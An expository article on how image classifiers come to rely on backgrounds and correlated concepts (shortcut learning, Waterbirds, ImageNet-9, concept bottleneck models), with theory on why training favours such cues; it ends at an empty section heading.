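# Background shortcuts in vision models and the faithfulness of concept explanations

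## Concepts, backgrounds and faithful explanations

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as the name of an animal or a diagnosis. Developers collect labeled photographs and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the program, usually a neural network, until its output agrees with the labels. Because the procedure measures only this agreement, the finished model may depend on the animal, the scenery behind it, or a mixture of the two that the developers didn't choose.

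It is therefore unclear whether the model will still work when the background changes, and whether an explanation of its predictions in familiar words describes what it computed. Those words refer to concepts, which are visual properties that a person can name, such as "red wing" or "snow". The background is everything in an image outside the object that the label refers to.

Suppose a nature reserve wants a model that sorts photographs into water birds, such as ducks and gulls, and land birds, such as sparrows and woodpeckers. In the reserve's photographs, most ducks are on ponds and most woodpeckers are in trees.

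### Average error and the group it hides

A loss function ℓ gives each prediction a penalty, which grows as the prediction moves away from the true label. Standard training looks for the model settings θ that make the average penalty over the *n* training images as small as possible:

average loss = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image and yᵢ is its label. The formula has no separate term for the background. If the reserve sorts its images into groups by label and background, the same average becomes Σ p_g · L_g, where p_g is a group's share of the images and L_g is the average loss within that group. A group that makes up 2% of the collection therefore has a weight of 0.02, however badly the model does on it.

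The numbers below are invented. They describe 1,000 test photographs from the same source as the training images.

| Group (invented numbers) | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird on water | 200 | 196 | 98% |
| Water bird on land | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Land bird on land | 700 | 693 | 99% |
| Land bird on water | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| All photographs | 1,000 | 957 | 95.7% |

Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the combination of label and background it handles worst, here 40%. The average accuracy of 95.7% does not reveal this weakness. A rule that ignored the bird and answered "water bird" whenever the picture contained water would score 90% on this collection but get every bird in an unusual place wrong. If the reserve used the same model somewhere that all four groups were equally common, average accuracy would fall to 78%.

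Gaps of this size do occur. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a standard network on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water scenes. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in the worst group.

Worst-group accuracy has weaknesses too. Someone has to suspect a cue, such as the background, before they can sort images by it, so the measure misses cues that nobody thought of. Small groups also give imprecise estimates. With 20 photographs, the 40% above has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The measure is also an average within a group, so it depends on which images the group contains. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), one training method had a high worst-group score on the original test data, but its score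 fell by about 34.7% when the mix of images inside the minority group changed.

### When a correlation is spurious

A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but need not hold where people use the model. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on the place of use. Water, for example, is real evidence of a water bird, and a birdwatcher who glimpses a distant shape on a lake will use the lake as a cue too. Relying on water may do little harm at a reserve that always photographs the same ponds and woods, but the cue fails in a city park where geese graze on the grass.

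Statisticians use "spurious" more narrowly, for any correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, show why that definition is poorly suited to prediction. For example, tidal range and night-time brightness both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but each quantity still predicts the other quite well.

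Of the 287 machine-learning papers that Bell and Wang classified, only 12 used a causal definition of spurious correlation. The most common criterion was whether a correlation generalises to new data (126 papers), followed by whether it is relevant to the task (104), whether it does harm (80) and whether a person would use it (53). A paper could count under more than one criterion. Bell and Wang complain that papers using the generalisation criterion rarely specify the new data. The complaint is fair, because no correlation survives every conceivable change, so every correlation would count as spurious unless the paper specifies where it needs to hold.

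Relevance is no better defined. Bell and Wang give the example of an ImageNet photograph of an angler holding up a tench. The person counts as irrelevant because ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, has "tench" on its list of labels but not "angler". The formal definition in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) has a similar problem. It requires the spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label, but water predicts the label very well in the training data. The requirement can hold only for some other population of images, which the definition does not specify.

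A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation, so it works in training but fails when the correlation breaks. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned the positions. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all pass the ordinary test, and telling them apart requires images from a different distribution.

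Researchers have not settled on one formal definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three in use: a feature that fails when the data shift, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes to the image can disrupt. They add their own measure, which compares pairs of images. For pairs with the same kind of bird on different backgrounds, S_background is the rate at which the model's labels match minus the rate at which the true labels match. S_bird is the same difference for pairs with different kinds of bird on the same background. The shortcut bias is (S_bird − S_background)/2. A model that relies only on the background has an S_background of −1 and an S_bird of +1, so its bias is 1. A perfect model scores 0 on both.

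An older name for the problem is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early twentieth century. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, and in 1904 a commission that included a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could, and 2 of 35 when he could not. He had been responding to the questioner, who unknowingly tensed as the taps neared the right number and relaxed when they reached it. His public performances could not reveal this because the questioner was always in view and knew the answer.

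### Coincidences inside the object

Objects can be correlated with their backgrounds, as ducks are with ponds, and concepts can be correlated with each other. Ducks have webbed feet and broad, flat bills, so a "webbed feet" score might rise because the picture contains a flat bill, even when the feet are under water. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of both kinds of correlation with fruit. A "Red Fruit" score may depend on the bowl holding the fruit or on another concept, "Circular Fruit".

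Correlations between an object and its background need different tests from correlations between the object's parts. Pasting a duck onto a lawn breaks its link with the pond but not the link between its bill and feet, because both parts move with the bird. The correlation between bill and feet also may not reduce accuracy. Ducks everywhere have both, so a model's labels can stay right while the explanation names the wrong part of the body. Raman and colleagues therefore distinguish generalisation from locality, the property that a concept score depends only on the image region where the concept appears.

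### Heatmaps, concept vectors and bottlenecks

A heatmap, or saliency map, marks the image regions that an attribution method credits for a prediction. The simplest methods calculate, for each pixel, how quickly the score for a class would change if that pixel changed. *Grad-CAM* (2016) starts from a late layer of the network, where each feature map records roughly where in the image a learned pattern occurs. It uses the gradient of the class score to weight these feature maps, then adds them up into one coarse heatmap. If the heatmap for a duck highlights the pond, the reserve has reason to worry that the model is relying on the background. But even a heatmap that highlights the wing doesn't show whether colour, pattern or outline mattered. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* that each heatmap also covers only one image, and that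 users cannot use it to test a concept of their choice.

Other methods work on a network's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer computes from an image. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a concept from those numbers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers because they take a reading without altering the model. A probe shows only that information is present, which is a weak finding, since Alain and Bengio's probes reached about 2% error on images of handwritten digits using a network that had not yet been trained. A concept is decodable if a probe can read it from the activations. The network relies on the concept if changing it changes the prediction. For example, "webbed feet" may be decodable from the activations of the reserve's network even if the network labels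 birds based on the water in the image.

Kim and colleagues try to get closer to reliance. An analyst gathers images that show a concept, say stripes, along with random images, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The concept vector *v* is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped examples. The sensitivity of a class to the concept, for one image, is the rate at which the class score h rises as the activations move along that direction:

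sensitivity = ∇h · v

Their summary score is the fraction of a class's images for which this number is positive. Since even a random set of images yields some vector, they refit the vector many times, typically 500, against different random images and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from one half. This test guards against noise, but it does not help if the striped examples share something besides stripes. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) also shows that concept vectors can be entangled, so that moving towards one concept also moves towards another.

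Some later methods use CLIP to take concept directions from text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors in a shared space, and it is trained to match each image in a batch with its text. It can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. In this way, it matched the accuracy of a standard network on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

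With a concept bottleneck model (CBM), developers build the concepts into the model from the start. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as two functions. The concept predictor *g* takes the image *x* and outputs one number, a concept score, for each named concept. The label predictor *f* takes only those scores and outputs the label, so the prediction is f(g(x)). For the reserve, *g* might give 0.9 for "webbed feet" and 0.1 for "pointed bill", and *f* would turn the pair into "water bird". A user who disagrees with a score can overwrite it and see how the label changes. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the two parts:

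- Independent training fits *g* to the annotators' concept labels and, separately, fits *f* to predict the class from those same true labels. The two meet only when the model is in use.
- Sequential training fits *g* first and then fits *f* to the scores that *g* produces, mistakes included.
- Joint training fits both at once, minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. As λ shrinks towards zero the model becomes an ordinary classifier.

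A post-hoc CBM is a bottleneck that developers fit onto a network they have already trained and leave unchanged.

Most research on CBMs uses CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species introduced in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) collected the photographs from Flickr, and crowd workers marked 312 visual attributes and the positions of 15 body parts. Koh and colleagues cut the attributes to 112 and gave every bird of a species the same values by majority vote. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that its images overlap with ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may already have been trained on some of the test images.

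On CUB, the jointly trained bottleneck of Koh and colleagues mislabelled 19.9% of birds, compared with 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential training and 17.5% for an ordinary network. Joint training is more accurate than the other two methods because the label loss also shapes the concept scores, but this can change what the scores mean. Koh and colleagues also trained a joint model to grade arthritis from knee X-rays, with very little weight on the concepts. When they replaced its concept scores with the true values, its predictions got slightly worse.

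### The two links

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model used. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. For example, "water bird, because of its webbed feet" is a plausible explanation regardless of what the model used.

For that sentence to be faithful, two conditions must hold. The score must respond to visible evidence of the concept it names, a property called grounding, and the label must depend on the information the scores carry about the named concepts. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) describes how each condition can fail.

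If *g* has learned to compute "webbed feet" from the presence of water, it gives a low score to a gull standing in a car park with its feet in plain view, and *f* answers "land bird". The label follows from a score that has nothing to do with the feet. This failure also makes manual corrections unreliable because, as Saralajew and colleagues argue, *f* learns what a score means from the scores that *g* supplies. If "curved beak" in practice tracks the species as a whole, a person who inspects the beak and corrects the score is unknowingly telling *f* something about the species.

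The link from scores to label can fail even when *g* responds to the feet. Scores are fractions, so if *g* tends to give ducks 0.93 and gulls 0.97 for the same webbed feet, *f* can use the difference to tell the species apart. This is one form of leakage, in which concept scores carry information about the label beyond what the named concepts express. Some designs also give the label predictor information that does not pass through the scores.

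To test grounding, researchers can cover the feet in the photograph and check whether the concept score falls. To test the link between score and label, they can change the score and check whether the label changes as the concept's meaning would suggest. High concept accuracy cannot replace the first test, because a model that has learned spurious correlations can still be accurate on validation images that share them, as Koh and colleagues concede in a footnote.

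A prediction can also be wrong even when its explanation is faithful. If the reserve adds "water in the background" to its list of concepts, the explanation may accurately show that the model labeled a duck on a lawn as a land bird because there was no water, but the label will still be wrong.

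## Theories of why training favours a correlated cue

A model can come to rely on the background because the background is better evidence about the label than anything the model can read from the object, or because the training procedure leads the model to use the background even though the object alone would be enough. In the first case, even a perfect training procedure would produce the shortcut, so developers have to change the data or the objective. In the second case, a different way of training on the same images might avoid the shortcut.

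### When the background is the better evidence

Suppose that half of the reserve's photographs show water birds and half show land birds, and that the background matches the label in 95% of them. Many of the birds are distant or partly hidden, so the model predicts the label correctly from the bird alone only 90% of the time. Suppose also that these errors are equally common on both backgrounds, so the two cues are independent given the label.

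The background is right and the reading of the bird wrong in 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 of the photographs. The bird is right and the background wrong in 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. When the two conflict, Bayes' rule gives the background's label a probability of

0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045) ≈ 0.68

Even the best possible predictor for these photographs therefore follows the background whenever the bird and background conflict. It is right 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a model that uses only the bird, but its worst-group accuracy is zero. Collecting more photographs at the same reserve would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

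If a sharper camera raises the share of correct bird readings to 97%, the bird's label has a probability of 0.63 when the bird and background point to different labels, so the best predictor now follows the bird. The background still makes it much less confident, and adds nothing only when the model can read the bird perfectly. This cause should therefore be strongest when objects are small, blurred or hidden.

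### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Networks can also ignore an object that predicts the class as well as the cue they use. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with handwritten digits stacked on top of photographs. One class always had a zero above a car and the other a one above a truck, so either half of the image was enough to identify the class. Shuffling the digits across the test images, with the vehicles left in place, reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling only the vehicles made essentially no difference.

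Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. In one of their synthetic datasets, the simplest feature needed one piece but allowed only 95% accuracy, while each of the other 49 needed four and allowed 100%. The networks still relied only on the simplest feature. Bayes' rule cannot explain this result, since the best predictor for those data would use the complex features.

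Part of the explanation is "gradient starvation", a term that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Training changes a network mainly in response to the images it still gets wrong or is unsure about. With the usual logistic loss, an image's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), where *m* is the margin, which grows as the network becomes more confident in the true label. When the network is undecided, *m* = 0 and this factor is 0.5. If the background of a duck photograph is enough to raise the margin to 4, the factor falls to 0.018, and the network learns almost nothing more about ducks from that photograph.

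*Gradient Starvation* (2020) turns this into a definition. Let s₁ be the strength of one feature in the training data, and let z₂ be how strongly the fully trained network responds to another. The first feature starves the second if

dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

Strengthening one feature makes the network less responsive to the other. The paper proves this for two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled, in a network simplified so that its output is linear in its parameters. It also demonstrates the effect with points on a plane. Shifting the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, made a network with 500 hidden units ignore one of the two axes. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not make the network use the second axis. The paper adds that starvation can help by preventing overfitting when the dominant feature also holds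 in the test data.

### When the background comes first

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for the network to learn the background faster than the object. Their model uses the following quantities:

- *y* is the label and *a* is the background, each either +1 or −1.
- α is the share of training images in which the background matches the label, so that *a* = *y*.
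- βᶜ is the strength of the core feature, here the bird. It measures how far a training step on one image moves the output for another image through the part of the network that processes the bird.
- βˢ is the strength of the spurious feature, the background, measured in the same way.

At the start of training, the bird's part of the output moves towards the true label at speed βᶜ/2. The background's part moves towards the label that the background suggests at speed βˢ(2α − 1)/2. The factor 2α − 1 is the share of matching images minus the share of mismatched ones, which pull the other way. The network therefore learns the background faster when

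βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

The background needs to be only about 1.11 times as strong as the bird to meet the condition if 95% of backgrounds match, but five times as strong if 60% match. When the condition holds, the expected loss on images with mismatched backgrounds at first rises above its starting value of log 2, while the loss on the other images falls. The bird predicts the label perfectly in this model, so the preference for the background comes entirely from the learning process.

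The theorem covers only an initial stretch of training and assumes that separate parameters process the bird and the background. It also assumes that the network is so wide that its internal features barely change (the "kernel regime"). Fazla and Hashemi do not give values for the two strengths, so a developer cannot use the inequality to predict what will happen with a particular collection of photographs. They do show the expected order on Waterbirds, where a standard network's outputs settled much faster for backgrounds alone than for birds alone.

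LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a two-layer network whose internal features can change during training. The network is trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small random batch of examples. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they agree, a rule called XOR. Neither number predicts the label alone, so the network has to combine them. The third number represents the background. It equals the label in a share α of the inputs, and the network can use it directly. The remaining numbers are noise.

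The theorem applies when exceptions are very rare, with 1 − α shrinking faster than 1/log *d* as *d* grows. With high probability, accuracy then approaches 100% on inputs where the spurious cue matches the label and 0% on the rest. This happens even with roughly as many examples as the network would need to learn XOR if the spurious cue were pure noise. Early in training, the network's signals for both cues grow exponentially, but the spurious signal has a head start of about √*d*. Once the matching inputs have large margins because of the spurious signal, the XOR signal grows more slowly, much as gradient starvation would predict.

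The outcome can be different if exceptions keep a fixed share of the data. In simulations with *d* = 100 and enough exceptions, some neurons picked up the XOR rule at around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Other neurons kept the spurious cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case, but in an idealised version with a single neuron the XOR signal grows at the rate

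2α(1 − α) · log(α/(1 − α))

The network learns the real rule at a rate of about 0.28 when 5% of inputs are exceptions and 0.014 when 0.1% are, which is about twenty times slower. Last-layer retraining is a repair that changes only a network's final weights, so it works only if the network already contains the useful feature. The simulations also support this premise.

Li and colleagues observed a similar order with coloured digits. Their network learned the colour quickly, and the digit's shape became dominant only later. They also found that randomness in the data can keep the colour dominant.

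These results suggest that exceptions drive the later learning, because the shortcut keeps producing errors on those images. The demonstration with points on a plane had no exceptions, and longer training did not help. But exceptions are not always enough. In the synthetic data of Shah and colleagues, the simplest feature failed on about 5% of examples, yet the networks never started using the other features.

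### Regularisation and over-parameterisation

A network can come to rely on the background without learning it first. Developers often add a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the loss, where θ is the model's weights and λ now sets the penalty's strength. This regularisation discourages large weights and often reduces overfitting. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies its effect on a linear model when the label depends only on the object and some noise, but the background is correlated with the object. To measure reliance on the background, the paper replaces the object with an unrelated one, keeps the background, and calculates the covariance between the model's output and the original label. Any covariance must then come from the background.

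Without a penalty, and with enough data to determine the weights, this covariance is zero on average. The penalty changes this, as an invented example shows. Suppose the bird and the background are each described by one number with variance 1, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.9, and the target equals the bird's number. With unlimited data and no penalty, the bird gets a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 0. With λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.725 and 0.225. The penalty depends on squared weights, so two moderate weights incur a smaller penalty than one large one, and the predictions change little because the cues usually agree. A very large penalty shrinks both weights towards zero, so the model relies little on either cue.

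Bombari and Mondelli prove that, given enough data and object features that are uncorrelated with one another, the penalty λ with the lowest test loss lies in the range where reliance on the background still increases with λ. The test data come from the same source as the training data. A developer who tunes λ on validation data from that source, as is usual, therefore selects a model that relies on the background to some degree.

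A network's reliance on the background also depends on how the background varies. The pixels of a blue sea change together, so a few directions in pixel space account for most of the variation. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar idea, defining a network as simple if projecting its inputs onto a few directions barely changes its output. When Bombari and Mondelli evened out the variation in the backgrounds of boat and truck photographs, reliance on the background fell, but the loss on ordinary test images rose.

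Over-parameterisation, which means having many more parameters than training images, can have the same effect as a penalty. Bombari and Mondelli prove this for a network with a wide, random first layer, where only the output layer is trained. The network's predictions approach those of a linear model with an extra penalty, which remains even when λ is zero. Its size depends on how non-linear the network's units are. At λ = 0, the network relied on the background with a common non-linear unit but hardly did with almost linear units. An ordinary two-layer network, with both layers trained, also relied substantially on the background with little or no penalty.

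### The choice of optimiser

If SGD favours simple features, an optimiser without that preference might be less prone to shortcuts. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) tests this by comparing SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used for its V4 language model. SGD takes larger steps in directions where the gradient is larger, while Muon rescales each update to a weight matrix so that it is about the same size in every direction. In simplified linear networks, SGD learns features one after another, from the strongest to the weakest, while a simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed.

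The researchers added one pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that gave away the digit. They then tested the networks on digits without the pixel and on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit. When the pixel was relatively faint, networks trained with SGD did better than those trained with Muon, because the digit was the stronger feature and the SGD networks learned mainly from it for longer. As the researchers made the pixel brighter, the SGD networks learned mainly from the pixel instead, and the Muon networks did better. A preference for simple features can therefore help or hurt, depending on which feature is stronger.

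"Simple" also has more than one meaning in this literature. If it means that a feature needs only a decision boundary with few linear pieces, a single pixel is about as simple as a feature can be. Yet when the pixel was faint, models trained with SGD relied more on the digit, so a feature's strength in the data mattered more than the shape of its decision boundary.

The comparison used small networks and measured each optimiser at the point in training when its accuracy on digits without the pixel was highest. A developer would need test images without the shortcut to know when to stop at that point. The experiment is good evidence against a general rule that one optimiser is safer, but it does not show which one a developer should choose for photographs.

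### Concepts that predict each other

Both causes can affect concept scores as well as class labels. When a duck's feet are under water, its flat bill is better evidence that they are webbed. CUB assigns concept labels by species, so the image is still labelled as showing webbed feet, and training rewards a model for using the bill to predict them.

Raman and colleagues give a theorem about how well a model can predict one concept from others. Suppose a model already predicts some concepts perfectly, and we want to predict another, "webbed feet". A clue is a rule such as "if the bill is flat, the feet are webbed". In this theorem α and β have new meanings. Each clue is wrong in at most a fraction α of the images to which it applies, and it applies to at least a fraction β of all images. Theorem 6.1 states that with *s* such clues there is a predictor for webbed feet that uses only the known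 concepts and has an error of at most

α + (1 − β)ˢ

The proof constructs the predictor, which goes through the clues in order, uses the first that applies, and guesses "absent" if none does. The first term bounds the errors from misleading clues, and the second bounds the chance that no clue applies. With α = 0.05, β = 0.3 and *s* = 8, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.11, so the model could score "webbed feet" with about 89% accuracy without using the feet.

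However, the proof multiplies the probabilities that each clue doesn't apply, which is valid only if the clues apply independently. It also assumes that a clue is no less reliable when the earlier ones don't apply. The theorem includes neither condition, and it can be false without them. If all eight clues always apply to the same 30% of images, and webbed feet are equally likely to be present or absent in the rest, the lowest possible error is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.365.

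Assuming that the clues are independent creates a different problem, because with these numbers all eight must then give the same answer. Two independent clues that each apply to 30% of images would both apply to 9%. If one indicated "webbed" and the other "not webbed", one of them would be wrong in every one of those images, but each can be wrong in at most 1.5% of all images. A predictor that gave the shared answer for every image, without using any concept, would meet the same 0.11 bound. We can therefore learn little about correlated concepts from the example, because it forces "webbed feet" to be almost constant.

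A simpler argument, which does not assume independence, also supports the main point. If "flat bill" and "webbed feet" have the same value in 95% of images, a model can use its bill score as its feet score and be wrong only 5% of the time. Like Theorem 6.1, this argument shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training will find it. Whether training does so has to be tested by experiment, and Raman and colleagues also ran experiments.

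### What the simplified models leave out

In the theories of learning speed and regularisation, the object and background are already in separate parts of the input. In a photograph, a network first has to locate the bird, which may be small, turned away or half hidden by a branch. A real background also contains several cues, such as water, reeds and light, and a network that stops using one may start using another.

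The theories also start from random or fixed internal features, while developers often start from a network pretrained on a large image collection. Such a network may already distinguish bills and feet well, which would change the relative strengths of the bird and background cues before the developer trains it further. The XOR analysis draws new examples at every step, whereas a developer usually reuses the same images many times. A large network can then memorise the few ducks on lawns individually and reach a low training loss without learning what a duck looks like.

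The theories of learning speed describe how a network learns a label without a layer of named concepts. A concept bottleneck learns dozens of concepts at once from shared internal features, and in joint training the label loss also changes those features. The inequality for bird and background does not cover that case, so a developer cannot use it to predict whether a "webbed feet" score will depend on the feet, the bill or the pond.

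## Experiments that change the background behind an object

To find out how networks trained on photographs use the background, researchers cut objects out of some pictures and paste them onto others. They can build a training set in which the background matches the label as often as they choose, or test a trained model on images in which only the background has changed.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to control the correlation between bird type and background in training. They labeled the seabirds and waterfowl in CUB, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, as water birds and all other species as land birds. They used CUB's outline of each bird to cut it out and paste it onto a photograph from Places, a dataset of scenes. The water backgrounds were oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds were bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds in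 each class had a matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images showed a water bird on land.

In the test set, half of each class appeared on each background, because the rare combinations would otherwise have had too few images to measure accuracy. The 97.3% average accuracy for ordinary training weights the four groups by their shares of the training set, so it mostly reflects birds on matching backgrounds and hides the 60.0% accuracy in the worst group. The network was pretrained on ImageNet and then trained for 300 passes through the data. By the end, it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 water birds on land, which it had probably memorised.

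After one pass through the training data, average accuracy was 93.8%, but accuracy in the worst group was 6.7%. The theories of learning speed predict this order. The imbalance between land birds and water birds probably contributed too. If 56 images are 5% of the water birds, there were about 1,100 water birds and 3,700 land birds, so a network that can't yet tell them apart is right more often if it predicts "land bird". A much stronger penalty on large weights gave 95.7% on average and 21.3% in the worst group. This fits Bombari and Mondelli's finding that such a penalty can increase reliance on the background, although Sagawa and colleagues also lowered the learning rate in that run. Ordinary training on the same images can therefore give a worst-group accuracy from 7% to 60%, while the average changes by less than four points.

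*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports a more direct test of a different model, in which either the bird or the background was erased from 1,000 test images. With only the background left, accuracy stayed above 90% in the two groups with matching backgrounds but was 30.3% and 34.5% in the other two. With only the bird left, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.5% to 78.1%, while accuracy in the two matching groups fell from about 98% to 89%. The background had therefore been helping the model when it matched the bird and hurting it otherwise. The separation of bird from background was rough because it relied on the model's own segmentation of the image.

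### ImageNet-9

Researchers chose the correlation in Waterbirds, whereas *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) measured how much networks rely on the backgrounds of ordinary photographs. Xiao and colleagues grouped part of ImageNet into nine classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 450 test images each, and used software to separate the objects from their backgrounds. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-9, is also the basis of a public test called the Backgrounds Challenge. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a common type of network, that they trained on unmodified photographs of the nine classes.

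| Variant | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unmodified | Unmodified | 96.3% |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with strips of background | Unmodified | 43.6% |
| Only-FG | Unmodified | Black | 84.1% |
| Mixed-Same | Unmodified | From another image of the same class | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | Unmodified | From an image of a random class | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Next | Unmodified | Always from the next class on the list | 71.2% |

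Guessing would give 11%, so the 43.6% shows that backgrounds carry usable information about the class. However, some of that information comes from the object, because the covered area reveals the object's size. A network trained only on objects against black still scored about 23% on images with the object removed.

The main measure is the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, which is 14.3 points here. The gap between the original photographs and Mixed-Rand is larger, at 20.7 points, but 6.4 of those points are already present when an object is moved to another background of its own class, which suggests that they come from cutting and pasting. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses the same two variants in matched pairs, keeping the object's pixels, position, size and class the same.

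The gap was 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes and 6 to 14 points for networks pretrained on all of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain the difference between the two groups. Training on four times as many images barely changed the gap, and splitting the nine classes into 144 reduced it by only 2.3 points.

The same study also removed the correlation between object and background from the training images. A network trained on a smaller set of unmodified photographs scored 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand. The same kind of network trained on images with random backgrounds scored between 71% and 72% on both. The correlation in the unmodified photographs had therefore caused the first network's reliance on backgrounds. The network trained on random backgrounds was less accurate on ordinary photographs, scoring 73.2% compared with 86.0%.

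In another test, Xiao and colleagues searched for backgrounds that would make the network predict the background's class instead of the object's, and found one for 87.5% of the objects. The most effective insect backgrounds made the network classify up to 52% of other objects as insects. These figures are worst cases from a search, not error rates for ordinary use. In unmodified photographs, misleading backgrounds accounted for only about 3% of one network's predictions.

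Xiao and colleagues also estimate that networks need the background to correctly classify about 35% of the images. They counted images that the network classified correctly with the original background but incorrectly with a random one. This probably overstates the dependence, because the network's accuracy also fell by 12 points when the new background came from the same class.

### Results for newer models

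Scores on these tests have risen since 2020. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a large version of CLIP scored 91.9% on Mixed-Rand, compared with at most 78.0% for the networks that Xiao and colleagues tested. The paper does not give CLIP's Mixed-Same score, so the improvement could come from better recognition in general, less reliance on backgrounds, or both.

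*LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports that a newly trained image encoder, a network that turns images into vectors, scored 97.0% on original images, 91.0% on Mixed-Same and 79.8% on Mixed-Rand. The paper emphasises that this encoder lost 17.2 points between original images and Mixed-Rand, compared with 18.1 for the better of two alternatives. But those drops include points lost because of the pasting itself. Between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, the new encoder lost 11.3 points and the same alternative lost 11.1, so the new encoder no longer has an advantage. Its 11.3-point gap is also no smaller than many of those from 2020.

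Newer models can also fail on Waterbirds without training on it, so the 95% correlation in its training set cannot explain these failures. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) classified the test images by comparing them with text. A medium-sized CLIP model scored 74.5% on average and 51.3% in the worst group. SigLIP 2, a more recent model of the same type, scored 72.4% and 50.9%.

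Rubinstein and colleagues found a much higher worst-group accuracy, 83.6%, for their CLIP model, which was larger and trained on different data. Isolating the bird before classification raised this to 96.0%, but that figure is optimistic because they used the true label to decide which part of the image to keep. When they chose the part without using the label, worst-group accuracy was 86.8%.

Zaazou and Thomas suggest that these models are vulnerable because they represent a scene almost as the sum of its parts. They pasted objects onto backgrounds and compared the vector for each combined image with the sum of the vectors for its object and background. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, averaged 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with about 0.72 to 0.75 for similar networks trained on ImageNet labels. These results are hard to interpret because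 CLIP-like models place all natural images in a narrow range of directions, which would raise the similarity even if the background had little influence. The background may also be present in the vector without affecting the label.

### Degrees of mismatch

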